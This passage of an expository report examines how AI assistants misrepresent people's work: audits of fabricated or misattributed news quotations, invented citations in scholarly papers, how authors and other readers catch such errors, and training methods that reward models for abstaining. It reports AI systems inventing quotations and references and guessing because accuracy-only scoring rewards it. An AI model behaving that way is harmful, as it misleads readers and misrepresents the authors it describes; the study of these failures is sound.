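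The journalists found significant problems with the quoted words or the person they were attributed to in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations. The figure was 4% for Copilot, which quoted least, and 20% for Gemini. The 12% isn't directly comparable to the BBC's earlier 13%, because the BBC counted quotations, while the second round counted answers that contained them. If each answer contained three quotations and each faulty answer had one bad quotation, problems in 12% of answers would mean problems in 4% of quotations.

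One example of what the graders found is an answer from Perplexity about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham. Under the heading "Key Quotes", it attributed a statement to the city council that does not appear in the cited article or, it seems, anywhere else. It also quoted Sharon Graham, who leads the Unite union, as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", when she had said that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". The answer kept her meaning but presented Perplexity's wording as hers, which is the same fault that Benj Edwards described in the Ars Technica article about Shambaugh.

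Attributing a statement to the wrong speaker can be as damaging as getting its words wrong. ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal as "balanced and fair", although the cited article named the minister. Gemini listed SVT, the Swedish public broadcaster, among the critics of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, when SVT had only reported what critics said.

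The journalists judged that 15% of answers using their outlet as a source misrepresented it through significant inaccuracies, including bad quotations. This is probably the most useful figure for authors, because it counts only answers that refer to the source's maker.

Some answers named an outlet without linking to anything it had published. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini introduced a list of causes with "according to CBC News", but none of its five links went to CBC. Unsupported attributions of this kind appeared in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The questions may have encouraged them, since each began with a request to use the outlet's own material where possible. The EBU suspects that Gemini responded by naming the outlet without using its material. People who ask about the fires without naming CBC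 would presumably see this less often.

An assistant that finds nothing on a topic can still misrepresent the source. Perplexity told the Georgian broadcaster GPB that its site had no information on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, then concluded that, according to the site, he had not. In other answers, assistants wrongly reported that an outlet had not covered a story. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

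The share of answers with significant quotation problems ranged from 2% to 25% across broadcasters, but each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers to the shared questions, and fewer than half of all answers contained quotations. Differences between languages and graders may also explain some of the variation, although the EBU tried to make graders apply the scale in the same way. The broadcasters also have an interest in the results, which they use to argue for regulation and for more control over their content. This matters more for judgements such as "insufficient context" than for quotations, which anyone can compare with the article.

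Many of the broadcasters normally block AI systems from reading their sites but lifted these blocks for the test, so the rates describe assistants that could fetch the articles. The audit did not cover cases like Shambaugh's, where the blog was blocking AI systems when the false quotations appeared. Assistants might do worse when a site blocks them.

The two rounds can be compared only for the BBC. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a change small enough to be chance. The second round also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants, and used only free versions, while the first included some paid ones. Newer models may therefore not be the only reason for the improvement.

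Both rounds are out of date, because ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o in each and Gemini on 2.5 Flash in the second. In October 2025, the broadcasters were looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Repeating it takes a lot of work, because some journalists needed several hours to check a single answer.

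### References to papers that do not exist

Researchers can check whether a cited paper exists without consulting an author, so they can check references on a much larger scale. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes an analysis by *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells citation-checking software. They started with more than 4,000 publications from 2025, chosen at random from five large publishers. The company's software searched for each reference in databases and on the web, then ranked the publications by how suspicious their references were.

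*Nature*'s journalists checked by hand the 100 publications that the software ranked as most suspicious. In 65 of them, at least one reference pointed to a publication that did not seem to exist. Another 22 were false alarms, with genuine references. The remaining 13 were unclear, for instance because they cited regional journals in other languages.

Invalid references appeared in 65 of roughly 4,000 publications, or about 1.6%. Applying that rate to the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 gives the article's estimate of more than 110,000 with invalid references. Sampling error alone could move the estimate to anywhere between about 85,000 and 140,000. The sample also took equal numbers from five big publishers, which have more money for checking than most, and the journalists did not examine a few hundred further publications that carried some risk. Both suggest that the true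 number is higher. But people can also garble references beyond recognition, so some of the 65 may have nothing to do with AI.

The increase over time is better evidence that AI is involved. Naddaf and Quill cite an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from three computer-science conferences, in which the share with at least one potentially hallucinated citation rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025. Human carelessness is unlikely to have increased that much in a year.

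These figures are shares of publications, and the share of references that are invalid is much smaller. If each of the 4,000 publications had 40 references, and 65 of the publications had one invalid reference each, about one reference in 2,500 would be invalid. Published papers have also passed through checks, and the software flags around ten times as many problems when publishers use it on new submissions. In January 2026, the editor of one political-economy journal rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions because of fake references.

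Some invalid references misattribute work to a real researcher. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist, learned of one that named him through a Google Scholar alert. Other references may cite invented papers under invented names, which harms readers but doesn't misrepresent any researcher. The *Nature* analysis did not count these two kinds separately.

It also did not cover citations that misstate what a real paper reports, which is the harder problem for an author like Ilves. People were making that mistake long before chatbots. Naddaf and Quill point to earlier research on such errors but give no rate. Anyone who finds them in papers written with AI needs to know how often people make them without AI before blaming the AI, because some would have happened anyway.

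### People make false claims too

For peer reviews, there is a human rate of false claims. In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) were developing a method to tell human reviews from AI ones, and wanted to know whether false claims could help identify the AI reviews. They took 30 papers submitted in 2021 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, before chatbots could have written the human reviews. Four models, including two versions of Gemini 2.5, were given the text of the same papers and wrote their own reviews.

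The researchers broke each review into separate claims and removed the roughly 25% that nobody could check, such as "the document is well-written". Another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, then compared the remaining claims with the paper. Its instructions were to flag only clear falsehoods about the paper's content, such as a claim that the authors had not tested their method on open-source models when the paper reports that test.

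Human reviews contained an average of 0.32 false claims each. AI reviews averaged fewer, from 0.03 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.17 for Qwen3-235B.

The AI reviews were also longer. Among reviews from that year's conference, they averaged about 32 claims, compared with about 23 in human reviews. That works out to roughly 1.4 false claims per hundred in the human reviews and between 0.1 and 0.5 in the AI reviews.

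Duarte and colleagues suspect that the models scored well partly because they engaged with the papers more superficially and made fewer specific statements. If so, a reviewer could score perfectly by writing only sentences that would fit any paper, like the compliment in Ilves's letter.

The judge was also a model, and it may flag fewer false claims in text that resembles its own. That can't explain the whole pattern, because the models with the fewest and the most false claims both came from companies other than Google, which made the judge. The researchers' manual checks mostly agreed with the judge's results. However, the sample is small. Thirty papers would have had about 120 human reviews, so the human average is based on about 40 false claims.

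This result may be consistent with the AAAI-26 survey, in which respondents thought that AI reviews made more technical errors than human ones. AI reviewers may seldom invent a paper's contents but more often draw wrong conclusions from them. Duarte's judge was instructed to ignore any claim that could have come from a misunderstanding or faulty reasoning, so it might well not flag a review that wrongly declares a proof invalid. The survey would count that as a technical error. The AAAI-26 system also used a different model and a much longer procedure.

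### What the model had in front of it

Guinzburg and other authors report that models repeatedly made things up, while Biswas and colleagues found no invented papers among 1,356 citations. The most likely reason is that the models had very different amounts of material to work with.

| Text under study | What the model had | What the checkers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI-26 reviews (Biswas and colleagues) | The full paper and web search | 1,356 citations | One wrong venue, no invented papers |
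| AI reviews of ICLR papers (Duarte and colleagues) | The full paper | False claims about the paper | 0.03 to 0.17 per review |
| Answers about the news (EBU) | Web search, with the broadcasters' blocks lifted | 1,053 answers with quotations | 12% with significant quotation problems |
| Literature reviews by GPT-4o (cited by Naddaf and Quill) | A request to write the review | 176 references | Nearly 20% fabricated |

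The last row comes from an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental-health disorders. Some of the references were fabricated, and 45% of the genuine ones contained errors, often a wrong or invalid DOI. Naddaf and Quill do not mention a search tool, so the model probably generated the references without looking them up.

The rows also differ in model, task and definition of an error, so the table cannot show how much of the gap is due to having the source text. For example, GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4o, and the AAAI-26 system checked its own drafts. In the newsletter writer's conversation, ChatGPT got the essay roughly right only once it had the text. This is consistent with the table, but it is a single case.

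Models can still make errors when they have the text. GPT-5 misread equations when it had only the PDF, and Zyskind's models exaggerated what earlier papers had covered even though they could assess those papers correctly. Providing the full text helps mainly against invented content, and less against bad reasoning about the work or a slanted account of its importance.

The average rate can therefore be low even when there are many alarming cases. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 authors each ask a chatbot about an essay they wrote. In 900 conversations the chatbot has the text, and it misdescribes 18 of the essays (2%). In the other 100 the link fails, and it misdescribes 60 (60%). Fewer than 8% of the authors receive a false account, but more than three-quarters of those who do are among the 100 whose link failed. Nobody seems to have measured the real figures. To do so, researchers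 would have to record whether the document reached the model in each conversation, which none of these audits had to do for ordinary users.

The samples also leave out the people in most of the case reports. The EBU asked about major news stories, which many outlets had covered, and the conference systems received each paper directly from the organisers or the authors. No study sampled marketing letters to novelists or chatbot conversations about obscure essays. The nearest figure for a paper behind a dead link, like Ilves's, is the error rate of over 98% that Zhong and colleagues found when models had to say from memory who wrote rarely cited papers. Describing such a paper's findings is a different task, and a model can get some of them right by guessing from the title.

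## Comparisons of readers: why an author notices what others accept

Every error in an audit or a case report is there because some reader caught it. There are two ways to catch a false claim about a text. A reader who knows the text may see at once that the claim conflicts with it. A reader who doesn't must first suspect the claim and then take the trouble to check it. The chance of catching a particular false claim is therefore

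P(catch) = K + (1 − K) × S × C

K is the chance that the reader recognises the claim as false from memory. S is the chance that a reader who doesn't recognise it as false becomes suspicious anyway, and C is the chance that a suspicious reader checks and finds the error.

Suppose three people read two false claims about Ilves's paper. The odd claim is that ending the evening buses doubled the clinic's death rate, and the plausible one is that delayed buses made patients miss appointments. Ilves remembers the paper well and has a copy. A transport researcher skimmed it years ago. A lay reader has never seen it and would have to get past a paywall to read it. The numbers are invented, and to keep the example simple, each claim makes all three readers equally suspicious.

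| Reader | K | C | Catches the odd claim (S = 0.8) | Catches the plausible claim (S = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilves | 0.90 | 0.9 | 97% | 90% |
| Transport researcher | 0.15 | 0.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Lay reader | 0 | 0.2 | 16% | 1% |

Ilves is about six times as likely as the lay reader to catch the odd claim, and about ninety times as likely to catch the plausible one. Plausibility lowers S, which matters a lot to someone who relies only on suspicion but very little to someone who remembers the paper. This is a problem for readers of AI text, because a model that predicts likely words tends to invent plausible findings. The transport researcher may be even less suspicious of the plausible claim than the lay reader, since people in the field expect missed appointments to rise when buses are unreliable.

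Checking also takes time. It is worthwhile when the chance that the claim is false, multiplied by the time that believing a false claim would waste, exceeds the time the check takes. If relying on a false finding would waste five hours, and getting and reading the paper takes half an hour, a reader should check only when the chance of an error is above 10%. That justifies checking a chatbot that is wrong one time in five, but not one that is wrong one time in fifty. The reader of the better chatbot sensibly stops checking and then believes all the errors that remain. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the same worry, that people might give up fact-checking once AI is accurate often enough. This reasoning doesn't apply to Ilves, who can check from memory without spending extra time.

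### Scientists reading about their own papers

The closest test of authors as readers is *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists and engineers, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, each chose three papers they had written and composed twelve questions about them. A system built on Mixtral 8x7B, a small and now old open model, retrieved passages from the papers and answered the questions. In a two-hour session, the participants first said what was wrong with the answers, then went through them again with a checklist of error types.

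All ten scientists found misinterpretations of their papers without the checklist, and eight found answers that missed a paper's main point. But only one noticed invented citation details, such as false page numbers or DOIs, before seeing the checklist, while eight found them with it. One scientist spotted a bad reference by chance, because it had their name wrong.

So K depends on the claim as well as the reader. Authors remember what they argued, but few remember their own paper's DOI. Ilves would probably reject the line about triage immediately, but might still overlook a wrong volume number in a reference to the 2019 paper, which a librarian with a catalogue would be more likely to catch.

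Authors also have an advantage when an answer leaves something out. One of the scientists worried that people who hadn't read a paper closely would never know that the system had omitted an important section. The second route doesn't work for omissions, because there is no false sentence to suspect.

The study can't supply a value for K. It counted the scientists who found at least one error of each type, not the share of errors they caught, and it had no comparison group of people reading about someone else's papers. The scientists also checked the answers against their own papers, and because their task was to find faults, they were more suspicious than an author opening a friendly letter. In the second part, they saw the same answers again, which may account for some of the checklist's apparent effect.

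### Missing an error in something you know

The formula treats recognition as a single step, but people can know a fact and still miss a statement that contradicts it. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, after the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports that in the original 1981 experiments, people fell for 52.3% of such questions despite knowing the relevant facts. The figure fell to 26.5% when the experimenters turned the questions into true-or-false statements that began with the wrong name.

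According to *The Moses illusion*, a reader inspects the wording closely only after noticing a possible mismatch. Moses is similar enough to Noah to escape notice, but nobody falls for the question when it names Nixon. Plausibility therefore makes the first route less reliable but doesn't rule it out.

In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) gave graduate students in biology and history questions with false assumptions, such as which US state the forty-niners searched for oil in (they were looking for gold). Students missed fewer errors in their own subject, but they still missed some, even when the errors were bolded and underlined. For example, some biology students tried to answer this question (The Conversation): "Water contains two atoms of helium and how many atoms of oxygen?"

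The sentence in Ilves's letter, "Your finding that delayed buses cause patients to miss appointments deserves to be far better known", likewise takes the false finding for granted and comments only on how well known it should be. If Ilves has a 95% chance of remembering the result but misses the contradiction 52.3% of the time, K drops from 0.90 to about 0.45, and the chance of catching the plausible claim drops from 90% to 48%. These estimates are probably too low, because most people know their own research better than they know Genesis. Even at 48%, Ilves would be far more likely than the lay reader to catch the claim.

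### Experts, users and planted errors

No published experiment appears to have presented authors, specialists and lay readers with the same false statements from a model. The closest results come from studies that each tested one group.

In *But it sounded confident*, 115 people judged the accuracy of medical advice from a chatbot. For one piece of false advice about chest pain, 42% disagreed that it was accurate, 27% agreed and the rest were neutral. In the false scenario that people recognised best, 76.5% disagreed. People can therefore recognise false advice fairly well without expert knowledge, at least when the question prompts suspicion and the subject is familiar, as headaches and fevers are to almost everyone. Hardly anyone is that familiar with a subject such as attendance records at one rural clinic.

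Suspicion also causes false alarms. About 30% of the same people rejected accurate advice about a child with a high fever.

In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, then had experts check the assessments. The experts gave the flawed assessments an average agreement score of 2.73, against 3.85 for correct ones, and scored a flawed assessment lower than a correct one 77% of the time. They rarely changed their own ratings of the videos, which is reasonable if they thought the AI was wrong. Still, people can notice an error without acting on it, and an author who spots an invented quotation may simply delete the email.

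Knowing a subject seems to help less with recognising machine-written text. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, medical experts correctly told the AI essay from the student's in 72% of decisions and humanities experts in 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert all identified chatbot replies to questions about medicines almost perfectly. The chatbot's replies were typically more than twice as long as the physicians', which presumably made them easier to identify. These results don't show that the evaluators could tell which replies were wrong.

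### Telling Dennett from a model

In an older experiment, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*) tested how well people who know an author's work can recognise that author's answers. They trained GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They then asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions, collected four answers from the model to each, and asked people to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

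Random guessing would score 20%. Schwitzgebel and colleagues expected experts on Dennett to score 80%, but the 25 who took part scored 51%. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs scored 48%, and the 98 ordinary participants scored about 24%. Some familiarity with philosophy evidently helped a lot, but specialist knowledge of Dennett added little.

Dennett would probably have scored close to 100%, because he could remember which answers he had given. The experts had to infer authorship from what he usually thought and how he usually wrote, and a model trained on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles could imitate both. For the same reason, experts miss false attributions that fit the supposed author.

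On one question, experts had a good reason to infer the wrong answer. The question was whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs. The model's answer was that some robots already had them. Dennett's was that smart machines don't have beliefs, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs was still to "have a baby". Eleven experts chose the model's answer and five chose Dennett's. Schwitzgebel (2025) defends the eleven in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*. For most of his career, Dennett was famous for arguing that anything whose behaviour we can predict by assuming it has beliefs does have them, including chess machines. He became more sceptical about AI late in life, but those views are a small part of his published work.

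### Twenty researchers and five names

Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave people even less information. Twenty graduate researchers in machine learning and related fields each read the titles and abstracts of five papers. For each paper, they saw the names of one real author and four other people who worked on similar topics, and said how confident they were that each was an author.

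The real author came first in 11% of the 100 judgments, second in 12%, third in 18%, fourth in 20% and last in 39%. Gloire and Mitra summarise such rankings with the mean reciprocal rank. A judgment scores 1 if the real author comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and the measure is the average of these scores:

(11 × 1 + 12 × 1/2 + 18 × 1/3 + 20 × 1/4 + 39 × 1/5) / 100 ≈ 0.36

The researchers' score of 0.36 is worse than guessing. Putting the five names in random order would give an average score of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5, or about 0.46. The confidence interval for the researchers' score runs from 0.31 to 0.41, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. They may have favoured better-known names, or the scoring may have placed the real author below other candidates they had rated with equal confidence.

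The model Qwen2.5-72B put the real author first 42% of the time. Gloire and Mitra call this a nearly fourfold improvement on people, but it is only about twice as good as random guessing.

Still, the result suggests that colleagues are poor judges of who wrote what. If a chatbot credits Ilves with a paper on rural transport that somebody else wrote, other transport researchers will probably see nothing odd. Gloire and Mitra acknowledge that more senior people might do better. Rejecting one false attribution is also a different task from ranking five names. Ilves would know the attribution was false without having to infer it.

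### Gell-Mann amnesia

An author who catches a chatbot misdescribing their work has learned something about the chatbot, but may not apply that lesson to its other answers. The novelist Michael Crichton described readers who find a newspaper story about their own subject full of mistakes, then turn the page and trust the next story. He called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it. Nielsen applies the idea to AI in *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*.

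In terms of the formula, catching one error should raise S for other claims from the same source. Crichton's remark predicts that it won't.

The evidence with AI is indirect. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, and 58% of those said they noticed them because of poor content, such as inconsistent or wrong answers. Such signs are easiest to see in a familiar subject, so a person could catch errors there and miss them elsewhere, much like Crichton's newspaper readers. But these figures don't show whether people trusted the chatbot less when the subject changed.

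Trusting a chatbot on other subjects can also be reasonable. Zhong and colleagues found that models make far more errors about rarely cited papers than about famous ones, so an author whose work is obscure sees a chatbot near its least accurate. Ilves could reasonably distrust everything it says about the 2019 paper and still believe most of what it says about *Hamlet*, but would be wrong to trust its account of another clinic study with six citations. A direct test would give authors either a false or an accurate account of their own paper, then measure how often each group opened the source of a claim about someone else's equally obscure paper.

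### When the author is wrong

Authors forget what they wrote, as the Guardian journalist who was asked about a nonexistent article knew. AI may be making this worse. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested how well people could recall which ideas and passages were their own and which came from a chatbot. They did best when they had worked without AI, and worst when they had used it for either the ideas or the writing but not both. They were also overconfident in their answers. An author who drafted a paper with a chatbot could reject a sentence that is in it, or accept one that isn't.

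People can even fail to notice when an opinion they have just given is reversed. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements. A hidden paper slip then peeled off the questionnaire and exposed reworded versions of some statements, so that a person who had agreed that governments should not monitor email now appeared to have agreed that they should. Each person discussed two reversed answers, and 69% accepted at least one. Many argued coherently for the view they had rejected a few minutes earlier. *Self-delivered misinformation* reports a later experiment with three altered answers, in which 72% of participants missed at least one.

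A paper that took two years to write is harder to forget than a tick on a questionnaire. People in the park were also more likely to notice a reversal when they had rated the statement strongly, although they still missed nearly a third of reversals of their most extreme ratings. Authors are probably most likely to miss misrepresentations of passing remarks, old blog posts and opinions they never held firmly.

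An author who enjoys a compliment also has little reason to examine the one wrong detail in it. Criticism, however, can lead authors to call a true statement false. Authors at AAAI-26, for example, had reasons to judge their reviews unfairly. The formula doesn't count these mistakes, so a reader who rejects everything would score 100%. Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements about various authors' work and 50 are false. The authors catch 45 of the false statements (90%), but they also reject about 48 of the 950 true ones (5%) because they dislike them. More than half of their complaints are then unfounded.

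### What a text says and what it implies

The critic W. K. Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley argued in *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), an essay about poetry, that authors have no special authority over their texts. They held that a poet's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging the poem. If the poet succeeded, the poem shows what the poet was trying to do; otherwise, readers have to look for the intention in letters or conversation, which are evidence about the poet. Because a poem consists of public language, readers can settle its meaning with dictionaries, grammar and the rest of the text, and asking the poet does not end the discussion.

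If this is right, Ilves can't refute a summary just by saying "that isn't what I meant". But most fabricated engagement concerns what a text contains, and an author needs no special authority to settle that. Anyone with a copy of the paper can confirm that the line about triage is not in it, though Ilves knows it sooner.

Wimsatt and Beardsley's reader has little trouble even with the ambiguous title. "Late Buses" could mean delayed buses, but the reader can tell from the rest of the paper what it means, without knowing what Ilves had in mind.

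What a text implies is more open to dispute than what it says. A reviewer might argue that the rise in missed appointments among patients over seventy is a reason to restore the evening buses. If the reviewer said that the paper recommends this, Ilves could rightly call the claim false. But if the reviewer offers the recommendation as their own inference, Ilves can only argue against it as any other reader could, for example by pointing out that the paper warns against basing policy on so few patients.

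The answer about robots shows that a statement can be accurate about a real author's work but not about his current views. If the model had written that Dennett's best-known work attributes beliefs to chess machines, the sentence would have been accurate even if he had since grown doubtful about machines. But the model wrote in the first person, as Dennett, and he was the better authority on his current views.

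## Trials of training: can a model learn to say it does not know a person's work

An author's memory helps only after a model has written something false. Developers would rather train the model to say when it does not know a person's work, and whether that works depends a good deal on how they score its answers.

### Why a guess never loses

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a test asks for the title of Ilves's 2019 paper, and a model has a 5% chance of guessing it. Guessing earns 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so the model should guess. Kalai and colleagues show that this holds for any chance above zero. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth could score such an admission below an answer with factual errors.

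Scoring models on accuracy alone can rank the less reliable one first. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026) ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors.

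The alternative is to charge for errors. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L. If the chance of being right is q, a guess is worth

q − L(1 − q)

on average. This is above zero only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold t, the tester sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives a penalty of

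L = t/(1 − t)

At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right is then worth 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. A guess with an 80% chance is worth 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2, so the model should answer.

Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the scoring rule in the question, as some human exams do. In February 2026 they tried this on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. Stating the rule in the prompt evidently isn't enough, at least for models of that generation, so the remaining option is training.

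### Training with a penalty

In early attempts, researchers found the questions that a model got wrong, replaced the answers with "I don't know", and trained the model to imitate the result. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) describes the usual test of success, which is whether the model still answers the questions it got right before training and declines the others.

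*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared R-Tuning, a labelling method, with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A right answer scored 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, which is the penalty rule with t = 0.5.

In this kind of training, the model learns from how each answer scores against the others in its batch. If the batch contains an abstention and a wrong answer, the abstention scores higher, and the model learns to decline such questions. If it contains an abstention and a right answer, the model learns to answer. Wei and colleagues also tried scoring both abstentions and wrong answers at −1. Abstaining then had no advantage over making up an answer, and the model soon stopped abstaining almost entirely.

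The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, which answered four sets of general-knowledge questions without any documents to consult. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstention scored as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
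| Reinforcement learning, abstention scored as 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

R-Tuning tripled the abstentions, but the remaining answers were no more reliable than before, so the model had not become better at separating what it knew from what it didn't. With the three-way reward, the model abstained about as often as with R-Tuning and lost only about one percentage point of right answers, so it was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong. R-Tuning looked better on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it raised the share in the last column from 27% to 46%, though the three-way reward raised it to 59%.

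Counting abstentions alone can therefore make a bad method look good. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of systems that can retrieve documents, reports that fine-tuning a three-billion-parameter model called Trust-Align raised its rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%. But the fine-tuned model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and it was right on 52.2% of those attempts, compared with 50.3% before fine-tuning. The training made it somewhat better at recognising unanswerable questions but hardly any better at telling its wrong answers from its right ones.

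### One model, many thresholds

A fixed penalty suits only one purpose. A 50% confidence threshold may be fine for a pub quiz, but someone writing a reference for Ilves would want a much higher one. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model trained to follow whatever threshold the user puts in the prompt.

Earlier researchers had tried this and found that the threshold made no difference to the model's behaviour. He et al. trace the failure to one step in the usual training procedure, which divides each score's distance from the batch average by the spread of the scores. In a batch that is half abstentions and half wrong answers, a penalty of 3 gives scores of 0 and −3, which lie 1.5 above and below their average. A penalty of 9 gives scores of 0 and −9, which lie 4.5 above and below theirs. Dividing by the spread,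 which is 1.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second, gives +1 and −1 both times, so the model receives the same training signal from either penalty.

They removed the division, but this created another problem. The penalty is 19 at a threshold of 95% and grows without limit as the threshold rises, so a few batches with high thresholds could outweigh the rest. They shrank all the scores in those batches by the same factor, which left the break-even point unchanged, and phased the shrinking in gradually so that the full penalties applied early in training.

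The training partly worked. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions that a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model declined to answer rose from about 19% to about 49%. The accuracy of the answers it did give rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. These figures are averages over eight tests.

The results on obscure facts matter more for authors than the average does. The model met every target on school-level mathematics problems, but on a version of SimpleQA, whose questions are about obscure facts, it fell short by 38 percentage points on average. A model with 30 billion parameters fell short by 37, and it got only 8.3% right when it had to answer every question. He and colleagues scored the models with a version of the penalty rule in which always abstaining earns zero, and both models scored below zero on these questions. The larger model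 scored −0.13, compared with −0.31 after ordinary training.

He and colleagues point out that errors on SimpleQA often come from missing knowledge, which limits how much the threshold can help. But an author would want the model to abstain in exactly those cases. The training used 30,000 problems in mathematics and questions that combine facts from several passages. It seems to have taught the model to judge its reasoning better than its memory, and a question about a paper with six citations tests memory.

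### Asking for a number

Instead of deciding whether to answer, a model can answer and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to do this with the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. An invented title offered at 90% confidence scores −0.81, and the same title at 10% scores −0.01. Damani and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its true chance of being right, so the confidence term doesn't tempt the model to give bad answers it can be sure are bad.

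Researchers trained a model on questions with some of the relevant paragraphs removed, so that it often lacked the information it needed. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell to 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six unfamiliar sets of questions the gap was 0.21, which is still large but much smaller than the 0.46 for ordinary reinforcement learning, which had made calibration worse than in the untrained model.

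Good calibration also doesn't stop a model from inventing things. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could be wrong every time and still be perfectly calibrated if it attached 0% confidence to each answer. A user could act on that number, but Ilves wouldn't see it if somebody copied only the answer into a letter.

A longer text, such as the letter to Ilves, makes several claims, and *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) argues that one overall confidence figure can't describe an answer whose claims differ in certainty. If a letter made five independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, there would be only a 33% chance that all five were. The paper's method trains a model to break its answer into separate claims and give a confidence for each. *UNCLE* (2025), which tests this skill, includes prompts that ask for a biography and tell the model to express uncertainty about anything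 unfamiliar. An author needs something close to this, since the ideal reply about Ilves would express confidence in the title and uncertainty about the findings.

### Reasoning models and missing information

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them to do so mostly on problems with checkable solutions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than the ordinary chat models they came from, even in mathematics and science, the subjects of their extra training. Giving one of them, s1.1, more room to reason raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same on one test and got worse on another.

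*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also compares reasoning models with their chat versions and attributes the gap to reasoning training. The seven models in the study wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones.

The damage looks reversible. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a method that increased abstention, cut the reasoning spent on unanswerable questions by 30–50%, and in most cases left accuracy on answerable questions roughly unchanged. Li and Gu (2026) needed even less intervention in *AbstentionOPSD*. They noticed that models often identify the missing information in their reasoning, then make a convenient assumption and answer anyway. This is much like Zyskind's gap between what models judge and what they tell the user.

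Li and Gu used a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and instructed it to abstain when information was missing. They then trained the original, without that instruction, to match the teacher's word choices on a single unanswerable arithmetic problem. After ten small updates, Qwen3 models abstained better on seven tests in mathematics, history and graduate-level science. For two model sizes, this worked better than training on more than a thousand examples. Li and Gu argue that the models could already detect a missing premise and only had to stop overriding that detection. Such overriding fell nearly tenfold.

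If that is right, the same training might help with an unopened PDF, since a missing file is a kind of missing premise. It would help less with the invented 2021 follow-up, because nothing in the input is missing or contradictory.

### Confessing afterwards

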